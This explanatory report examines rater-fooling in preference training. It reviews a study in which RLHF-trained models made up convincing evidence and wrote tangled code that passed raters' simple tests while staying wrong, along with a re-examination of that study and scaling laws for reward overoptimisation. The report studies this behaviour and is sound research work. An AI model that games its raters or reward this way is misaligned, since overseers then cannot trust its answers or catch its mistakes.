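# Rater-fooling in one-round laboratory studies and in repeated production preference training

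## How does preference training work, and how does a laboratory run differ from a production one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary faithful. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model using those predictions as its reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text continuation and summarisation at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied it to a general chat assistant at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

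People sometimes approve of wrong answers, so training a model on their approval may make its mistakes harder to catch instead of rarer. This report calls that effect rater-fooling. The best-known direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which used small models and trained each one once. Companies train larger models over several rounds and publish little about it. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, counts the collection of human ratings among the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human ratings along with the methods they used to collect them. It is therefore unclear whether the laboratory result understates or overstates rater-fooling in production, and the answer depends on how the training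 works.

### The training loop

Preference training starts from a model that already answers questions reasonably well, usually because developers first trained it to imitate good human-written answers. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y.

Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. In the Anthropic project, paid crowdworkers chatted with the assistant. At each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give consistent numerical scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials. But a comparison shows only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

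The next step is to fit a reward model to these choices. This is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a chance of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher has a chance of 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the real choice, so it is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores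 that answer 1 point lower. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

The policy then trains on a large number of prompts. It generates answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gradually makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody needs to read these answers. Bai and colleagues used about 506,000 prompts at this stage, 369,000 of them written by a language model.

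Left to itself, this process tends to push the policy towards odd answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose training has made an answer twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which researchers use to measure how far the policy has moved. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

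At the optimum of the penalised objective, which Liu and colleagues set out, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the answer's score and β is the penalty coefficient. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a mistake by the reward model, so small errors in the scores can cause large changes in behaviour. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that they could have dropped it. In a run like that, the amount of training presumably limits the drift from the original model more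 than the penalty does.

### What the score stands for

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that discussions of RLHF often run together. True quality, R*, is what the developer wants, for example that a program works. Establishing it can take several experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Human approval, R^human, is what raters say under their real working conditions, with minutes to spare and no specialist help. The proxy reward, R^train, is the score that the policy trains on, which usually comes from a reward model. If all three sit on one scale, the total error of the proxy splits in two:

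$$R^{\text{train}} - R^{*} = (R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}) + (R^{\text{human}} - R^{*})$$

A policy that gains from the first bracket is exploiting the reward model. Wen and colleagues give the example of a policy whose reward model came from upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange. The policy drifted to long answers of lower quality. They class this as a case that does not mislead people.

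Rater-fooling is a gain from the second bracket. In one case from the experiment, a program passed all four tests that a rater wrote for it, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only about 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests.

These need different remedies. Raters who see the long-winded answers will mark them down, and the next reward model will learn from those ratings. If the same raters see the faulty program, they approve it, and their approval becomes training data. More ratings from the same people under the same conditions should shrink the first bracket, but they don't change the second. For example, Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reward dead links.

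The boundary is less clear in practice than in the equation, since a reward model learns its raters' weaknesses and also makes mistakes of its own, and one answer can gain reward from both. Wen and colleagues also argue that fooling people is harder than exploiting a reward model, because the policy is trained directly on R^train and only indirectly on R^human, so a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people. The model doesn't have to intend any of this, because training reinforces whatever raised the score.

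Human approval alone cannot reveal rater-fooling, because approval also rises when answers improve. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, is a better measure. If a model gives 50 wrong answers out of 100 and raters accept 20 of them, the rate is 40%. If the model still gives 50 wrong answers after training but raters accept 30 of them, the rate has risen to 60% while accuracy has not changed.

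Many experiments on this kind of training use no human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for example, replaces them with a "gold" reward model, which supplies the ratings and later judges the trained policy. This makes it cheap to study overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. But because the gold model represents both human approval and true quality, the difference between the two is zero by construction. These experiments therefore measure reward-model exploitation but cannot detect rater-fooling.

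### Rounds

In each round of preference training, developers collect ratings of the current policy's answers, update the reward model, and train the policy. The simplest setup has only one round, and all the ratings are of the starting model's answers or come from an existing dataset. Ziegler and colleagues call this offline collection. As training changes the policy's answers, no new ratings are collected to cover them. The reward model learns from a limited sample of answers and can assign badly wrong scores to answers unlike any in that sample, which *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls misgeneralisation. Because training searches for high-scoring answers, the policy tends to end up producing these unfamiliar ones.

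Online collection means gathering ratings on the policy as it changes. The textbook version, as in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), samples two answers from the current policy at each iteration, adds the new comparison to the earlier ones and refits the reward model on all of them. Actual projects use the term more loosely. Ziegler and colleagues collected ratings during a single training run and refitted the reward model 19 times. Bai and colleagues finished training a policy, collected crowdworkers' ratings of it, mixed these with the old ratings, and then trained a new policy rather than continuing with the old one. Lambert notes that in practice "on-policy" ratings are often just ratings of answers from the same family of models.

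These choices affect how far a policy can drift from the original model. If each round continues from the previous policy, drift can accumulate, whereas restarting from the original model each round resets it. Two projects that both report five rounds may therefore have applied quite different amounts of optimisation.

### Where production runs differ

A typical laboratory run takes a fixed set of ratings, fits one reward model and trains one small policy against it. Production training may differ on all of these points, and it often adds other signals, such as ratings by AI systems and automatic checks of code or mathematics. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI ratings in training the latest models. The part of production training that uses human ratings differs from a laboratory run in four ways, and there are reasons to think each could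 increase or reduce rater-fooling.

The most obvious difference is the number of rounds. Fresh ratings let people reject flaws that the previous policy was rewarded for, provided that they can see them. They also give developers a chance to notice a problem and rewrite the instructions. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, gave their raters regular feedback and revised their procedures as the project went on. A one-round experiment leaves out these corrections. On the other hand, suppose that raters reliably catch arithmetic slips but miss invented citations. Each round then trains away the slips and rewards the invented citations, and after several rounds the remaining wrong answers are mostly the kind that raters miss. The false positive rate could rise even while the number of wrong answers falls.

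Developers may also reuse reward models and old ratings. If the reward model is frozen, its scores aren't corrected as the policy changes, which should increase reward-model exploitation. The effect on rater-fooling is less clear. If the frozen model has flaws that people don't share, the policy may learn to exploit those and produce answers that raters reject at a glance. The effect of old ratings is also unclear. Developers sometimes keep them in the training data throughout, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports of Meta's Llama 2. Those ratings mostly concern answers from weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot, so they may be more reliable than newer ones. But they carry little information about the current model's subtle mistakes.

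Optimisation strength is how hard training pushes the policy towards the proxy reward. KL divergence is the usual measure, but a rough one, because the relation between KL and quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* depends on the optimisation method. Stronger optimisation gives the policy more chance to find answers that fool people. With still more optimisation, the answers may become repetitive or exaggerated, as Liu and colleagues describe, and raters then rate them lower, so measured rater-fooling falls while overoptimisation gets worse. Developers rarely ship such a policy. But a developer who chooses among saved versions by which one raters like best is again optimising for human approval, and this can favour a version that fools them. The safe amount of optimisation probably depends on the ratings too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats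 the policy's divergence and the quantity of preference data as separate budgets, and a laboratory run usually has less data than a large developer's.

Laboratory and production runs can also differ in the size of the model and the dataset. Wen and colleagues trained policies with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and fitted their reward models to 8,525 ratings in one setup and 38,716 in another. Two years earlier, Bai and colleagues had used models with 52 billion parameters and about 160,000 comparisons, and they warned that conclusions from small models could mislead if "naively extrapolated to larger models". A larger policy should give fewer wrong answers, but it may also be better at making the remaining ones look right.

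A reward model's size and the amount of its training data affect which errors a policy can exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of methods that train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. If the same is true of reward models, a policy trained against a small one should learn crude exploits that people notice. A large reward model trained on many ratings predicts its raters better, so the policy has less of the model's own error to exploit. But it also reproduces the raters' blind spots more accurately, and these make up a larger share of the remaining error.

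## What did the best-known laboratory study find, and has it held up?

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training, with no attempt to make a model deceptive, would still make its wrong answers more convincing. Most earlier experiments had deliberately induced deception, for example by instructing a model to mislead people or training it on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues instead used what they regarded as a standard pipeline and paid people to judge answers from before and after training. People approved more of the answers after training, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. A later re-examination of the code found that in the reading half of the experiment, the policy and the reward model had lacked most of the information they needed to get answers right, so the reading result is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. The programming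 result is less affected.

### Two tasks and three rewards

Both tasks have known right answers, so the experimenters could compute true quality automatically. QuALITY is a reading test. Each question comes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), and groups of three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answer. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to pick one and write an argument for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

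The reading policy started from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and the programming policy from DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The experimenters trained the reading policy to imitate 531 answers with arguments and the programming policy to imitate 2,148 reference programs. They then ran PPO with a fixed reward in each run, trying two rewards for reading and one for programming.

The task-specific reward model for reading learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. Humans or GPT-4 had written the arguments, and the judges had no time limit. The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

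For programming there were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so the experimenters wrote a rule that imitated raters. In a pilot study, raters had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, where the simplest tests were those that most of the starting policy's programs passed. The rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, which was close to the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the raters' verdicts (0.49).

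For the human study, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, for the reading task and 20 students for the programming task. They kept 35 reading raters and 10 programming raters after a trial that screened out people who agreed with everything, cheated or were careless. Reading raters had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Programming raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test inputs. Raters judged both policies on 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was right on a five-step scale. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure rater counted as rejecting the answer. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

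Raters spent 150 hours rating across the whole study. Programming probably accounts for about half of that, because 500 judgements at a little over nine minutes each come to 76 hours if one person judged each program.

### What changed after training

| Setting | Change in approval | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
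| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the general reward model, Wen and colleagues found that it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options.

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that the false positive rate increased "by 24.1%" on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, but in relative terms the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose 59% on QuALITY, a reading task, and 62% on APPS, a programming task.

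The experimenters calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong, so a change in which questions were hard can't explain the rise. This restriction makes the sample smaller. Of the 250 questions, 200 were a balanced mix of those both policies got right and those both got wrong, which presumably leaves about 100 for this measure. If the judgements are independent, the standard error of each rise is about 7 points. Rises of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but the true figures could easily be ten points higher or lower.

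Unlike the false positive rate, the rater error rate includes right answers that raters reject as well as wrong ones that they accept. In the task-specific reading setting, it was 58.5% after training, which is worse than guessing at random. If about half of the answers were right, the figures imply that raters approved about 55% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones before training, and about 48% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones afterwards. This calculation is rough because the false positive rate comes from a subset of the questions, but it suggests that after training, raters were more likely to approve wrong answers than right ones.

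Wen and colleagues checked whether the result came from a few gullible raters or from raters trying less hard on the trained policy's answers. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading settings and for 90% of the programming raters. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both policies, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

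### How wrong answers got past the raters

In the reading task, both policies made up evidence. The starting policy's made-up evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained policy's evidence fit the answer it was defending. One question asked why a doctor could examine an alien called Parks without becoming suspicious. Both policies chose the wrong answer, that Parks's disguise was too good, and both offered a quotation from the doctor. The rater of the starting policy's answer wrote that the evidence did not support it, while the rater of the trained policy's answer accepted it because the evidence directly said the disguise was good. The trained policy also tended to argue for one answer throughout, whereas the starting policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

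Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed every test a rater wrote, usually three to five, while those from the starting policy typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters found the logic harder to follow and relied on tests instead. In one problem, the program had to decide whether two parallel lines could cover a set of points. Raters could follow the starting policy's program well enough to notice a missing condition. The trained policy's program passed 33% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the starting policy's, but raters couldn't follow it, and it passed all three tests they wrote.

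The reward consisted of simple tests, so it is not surprising that the policy learned to write programs that pass them. The raters wrote different tests from those used in training, so the policy had learned something general about what simple tests check. The tangled code is harder to explain, since nothing in the reward directly favoured it.

To test whether the imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained further policies on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. The comparison is fairly clean for programming, but the reading control changed both the accuracy of the reward and whether it scored the argument at all. The reward for true correctness in reading depended only on which option the policy picked, so training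 did not reward persuasive arguments. Raters often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect the problem without raters. In earlier work, a probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, at picking out flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On programs from the model Wen and colleagues trained, the method did little better than guessing. If this holds more generally, success at catching deliberately built deception is weak evidence that a method will catch deception that training produces by accident.

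### What the re-examination found

The main challenge comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to build on the study and began by re-running its code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the proxy reward went up during training and accuracy went slightly down. But their trained policies gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The starting policy that the original team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

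Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the answer. For 86% to 88% of questions, it did not. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full text, so the estimate is probably not far off. Even a perfect reward could therefore have done little to improve this policy's reading, because a policy that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would reach only about 56% accuracy. Hints in the answer options might add a little.

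The reward models had no good way to recognise a right answer, just as the policy had no good way to find one. During PPO, neither reward model received any of the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument. The task-specific model had not received the stories while learning from human judgements either. Without the story, a reward model cannot check whether a quotation is real, so it can reward little except how convincing an argument sounds.

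Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They gave both models the full story and switched to Llama-3.1-8B, because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens. They had the policy write its reasoning before its answer instead of after, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the proxy reward rose with it.

Because Chandna and colleagues had changed several things, they also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full story was responsible for most of the learning. But accuracy no longer fell while the proxy reward rose, even though the information was missing again. Either the new base model or the new instructions must have removed that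 pattern, and they did not test which. The ablation is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information, and better supports their other conclusion, that the original result is fragile.

A larger gap is that Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They count a run as reward hacking when the proxy reward rises and accuracy falls. That test can miss rater-fooling, which can increase while accuracy stays level. In the original study, accuracy fell by less than two points in this setting, and the striking change was in what people accepted. Chandna and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that exploiting the reward model is an important precondition for fooling people. That seems right for policies that learn nothing else, but it is less clear for a policy that is becoming both more accurate and more persuasive.

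The repaired policy still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and it is unknown how convincing those answers were. If raters had accepted wrong answers at the same rates as in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after, the wrong answers they accepted would have fallen from 24% of all answers to 20%. Training would therefore have done some good, unlike in the original study, even though raters would have missed a larger share of the wrong answers.

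The repair may also have done more than fix bugs. The new instructions tell the policy that a checker will mark each quotation as verified or unverified against the story, and they tell the reward model to distrust unverified quotations. This targets invented evidence, one of the main ways models misled raters in the original study. Production pipelines don't necessarily have an equivalent check for every kind of claim a model makes.

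Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings. They expect the task-specific reading setting to have the same flaws, which is reasonable because its reward model had even less access to the stories, but they did not train a policy on it. Limited computing time was part of the reason. Each run with full stories took eight Nvidia A100 processors about three days, or roughly 580 processor-hours, and they could do only one run at a time. Repairing the whole study would take several such runs and around the original 150 hours of rater time.

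For programming, Chandna and colleagues inspected the code without retraining. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which shortened roughly a third of them, and also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Some policies may therefore have worked from incomplete problems, and the limit on program length may have favoured dense code that raters find hard to read. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the team wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming effect.

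### The original authors' reply

That forum version included a reply from the original authors, who defended the setup on three grounds.

They argued that truncating long inputs is common in popular training software, including the library they used. They agreed that the leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts but said that many others may not. This is a fair point about smaller developers, but it applies much less to the largest models. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

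They said they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model for realism, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. They added that the judges in the earlier debate experiments didn't have the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The study's own raters also had the story. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about a fifth of it in three minutes, but that is enough time to look up a quotation. The reward model therefore had less information than the people it stood in for, which widens the gap between the proxy reward and human approval and makes the reward easier to exploit.

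On the other hand, the tricks also worked on raters who could see the story. If the policy had learned only to exploit a reward model that could not see the story, these raters should have rejected more of its answers, but they approved more. The experiment therefore shows that persuasive habits learned from a poorly informed grader can carry over to better-informed people, at least when those people are in a hurry.

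Wen and colleagues' last argument concerned intent. They described the work as a model organism, a system built to have a particular problem so that researchers can study it. They said that the flaws in the reward were part of the design but the deception was not, since they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the policy to deceive people. They added that intentionality is a spectrum. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper claimed to study "standard, innocuous practices" and never mentioned these features. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table in the paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could not have worked out from the table what each model was given.

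Whether production training shares the study's conditions matters more here than whether the result should be called intended. The original team's reply defends the conditions as realistic for some developers, but does not show that rater-fooling of this size would occur without them.

### Artefacts, and consequences of a short, small experiment

The cut stories and the reward model's missing passage look like laboratory artefacts. A developer with a long-context model would have no reason to cut the inputs to a tenth of their length, and a developer who read a batch of outputs would notice that the policy nearly always answered B. The reading results probably overstate how much rater-fooling one round of competent preference training produces, though these two studies alone don't show by how much.

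A weaker version of the same problem occurs outside the laboratory. Raters and reward models often lack something they need to judge an answer, such as a document, a specialist's knowledge or time to run the code. A policy can then gain reward by sounding right and may gain little by being right. The reading experiment is an extreme case, in which the policy had almost no honest way to earn a higher reward. How far its findings apply to production depends on how often similar conditions arise there, which neither study measured.

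The single round and frozen reward, by contrast, are ordinary features of laboratory studies. The experimenters trained the reward models for the reading task on arguments by people, GPT-4 and other chatbots, and never updated them on the trained policy's own arguments. Fresh ratings might have corrected some of the policy's habits, since raters still rejected about 35% of its wrong answers after it was trained with the task-specific reward model. But they accepted the other 65%, and if the rough calculation above is right and they approved wrong answers more often than right ones, a second reward model fitted to those verdicts would have learned to prefer wrong answers. Giving raters more time or better tools would have helped more than another round of three-minute ratings.

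Fresh ratings would also have missed the habit of always giving the same letter, because a rater who sees one answer at a time cannot know that the policy had answered B to the previous 50 questions too. Someone has to look at the answers together to find the habit.

The small policy contributed because Llama 2's input limit was too short to hold an average passage in full. It is less clear that size itself mattered. Chandna and colleagues used a model of nearly the same size, which became much more accurate once it had the stories. Information and instructions seem to have made more difference than the extra billion parameters.

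The programming experiment is harder to dismiss. The policy saw the full text of about two thirds of the problem descriptions, solved about 35% of the problems before training, and improved when trained on true correctness, so it could have earned more reward by solving more problems. Training on two simple tests still raised the false positive rate by 18 points. But the reward came from a fixed rule, not from a reward model learned from ratings, so the experiment is closer to training a coding model against a weak test suite than to preference training. To change the reward, the developer would have had to add harder tests, because collecting more human ratings would have had no effect on it.

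## What happens when a model is optimised harder against one fixed reward model?

Wen and colleagues tested each policy after one set period of training against a fixed reward, so their results can't show whether a shorter or longer run would have produced more rater-fooling. Other researchers have studied training length closely, mostly in simulations that measure reward-model exploitation, and find that quality rises and then falls as training continues. Researchers who stop training at different points can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

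### A simulated rater

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the standard experiment, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality through a long training run with human raters is expensive, because small differences between successive versions take many comparisons to detect. They therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had earlier trained on human ratings. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, scaled so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation of gold scores.

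They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself stays the same. It writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold reward R followed a simple formula once they measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

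The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The a term is the gain from optimising, and the b term is a loss that grows with distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Those values of n correspond to KL divergences of about 6 and 10. They picked the reinforcement learning formula from several candidates because it fitted and extrapolated best. That formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

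The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from the experiment shows how this happens. From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34.

Noise in the proxy's scores cannot explain a fall like this on its own. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise with half the variance of the gold scores. If both follow a bell curve, two thirds of any gain in proxy score is real, so more optimisation still helps, though by less than the proxy score rises. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on answers unlike those in its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learns from its data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They attribute the b term mostly to errors of this kind.

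### Where quality peaks

The slope of the reinforcement learning formula is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

$$d^{*} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$$

In an invented system with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the gold reward peaks at 3.09 when d = 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106. At twice that value of d, the reward has dropped to 1.90. It reaches zero at a KL divergence of about 786, where the policy is no better than before training.

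Whatever a and b are, 61% of the best gain remains at twice the d where the gain peaks, and none remains at about 2.7 times that d. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under this law, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one loses all the gain.

Suppose two laboratories study the invented system. One compares KL 4 with KL 25, finds that the gold reward rises from 1.58 to 2.59, and reports that harder optimisation improves the model. The other compares KL 106 with KL 425, finds that the gold reward falls from 3.09 to 1.90, and reports the opposite. Both have measured correctly. A third laboratory that tests only the starting policy and the policy at KL 425 would report a gain of 1.90 without learning that the gold reward had peaked earlier.

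The peak also moves a lot when the reward model changes slightly. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a was about the same for every proxy, while b fell as the proxies got larger. Raising b from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the peak from KL 106 to KL 20 and lowers the best gold reward to 1.79. Training to KL 106 against this weaker reward model gives a gold reward of 0.69. One project can therefore stop at its peak while another, trained for the same number of steps to the same KL, stops far past its own.

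KL is an even worse guide when comparing different optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Best-of-n would need more than 10^46 answers per prompt to reach a KL of 106. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

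### More ratings, and a penalty for drifting

More ratings delay the decline, but the returns diminish quickly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Repeating the same data did not help. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Both of Wen and colleagues' reward models had more than 2,000 ratings. But human ratings contain random noise, unlike the gold model's verdicts, so the threshold may be higher for them.

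Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards across answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best answer covered. The expected best of n draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log n) above the average.

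They advise letting the KL budget grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the safe budget and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Bai and colleagues had about 19 times as many comparisons as Wen and colleagues used for their smaller reward model. By this rule, that would support a KL budget about a third larger, or proportionally more if p is small. A large developer's extra ratings may therefore increase the safe budget less than one might expect.

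The proof assumes that gold rewards are independent and follow a bell curve, and that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. It puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't give the rate of decline when a developer optimises too far. It also doesn't cover collecting ratings on the policy as it improves, which is how developers usually try to get past the limit.

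To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward each proxy allowed rose with √(log M). The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones, a third of which had been reversed at random. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit they attribute to more ratings may therefore come from more varied prompts.

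This newer study uses more data than Gao and colleagues' but doesn't optimise harder. It stops at picking the best of 8,192 answers, a KL of about 8, and uses no reinforcement learning. Its budgets can't be applied directly to a PPO run, where a KL of 8 represents much less optimisation.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty guarded against overshooting no better than stopping early did. The gold reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. For a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. PPO's own limit on how far each update can move the policy seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons that Gao and colleagues could not explain. They warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, readers can tell little from a published penalty coefficient about how hard a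 developer optimised, unless the developer also reports the final KL and some measure of how good the reward model was.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on rated pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues tested whether overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model to exploit. They used DPO and two related methods, with three model sizes and seven penalty strengths. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones.

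Quality again rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. When the penalty was weak, the models often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall in quality but don't settle the exact shape of the curve.

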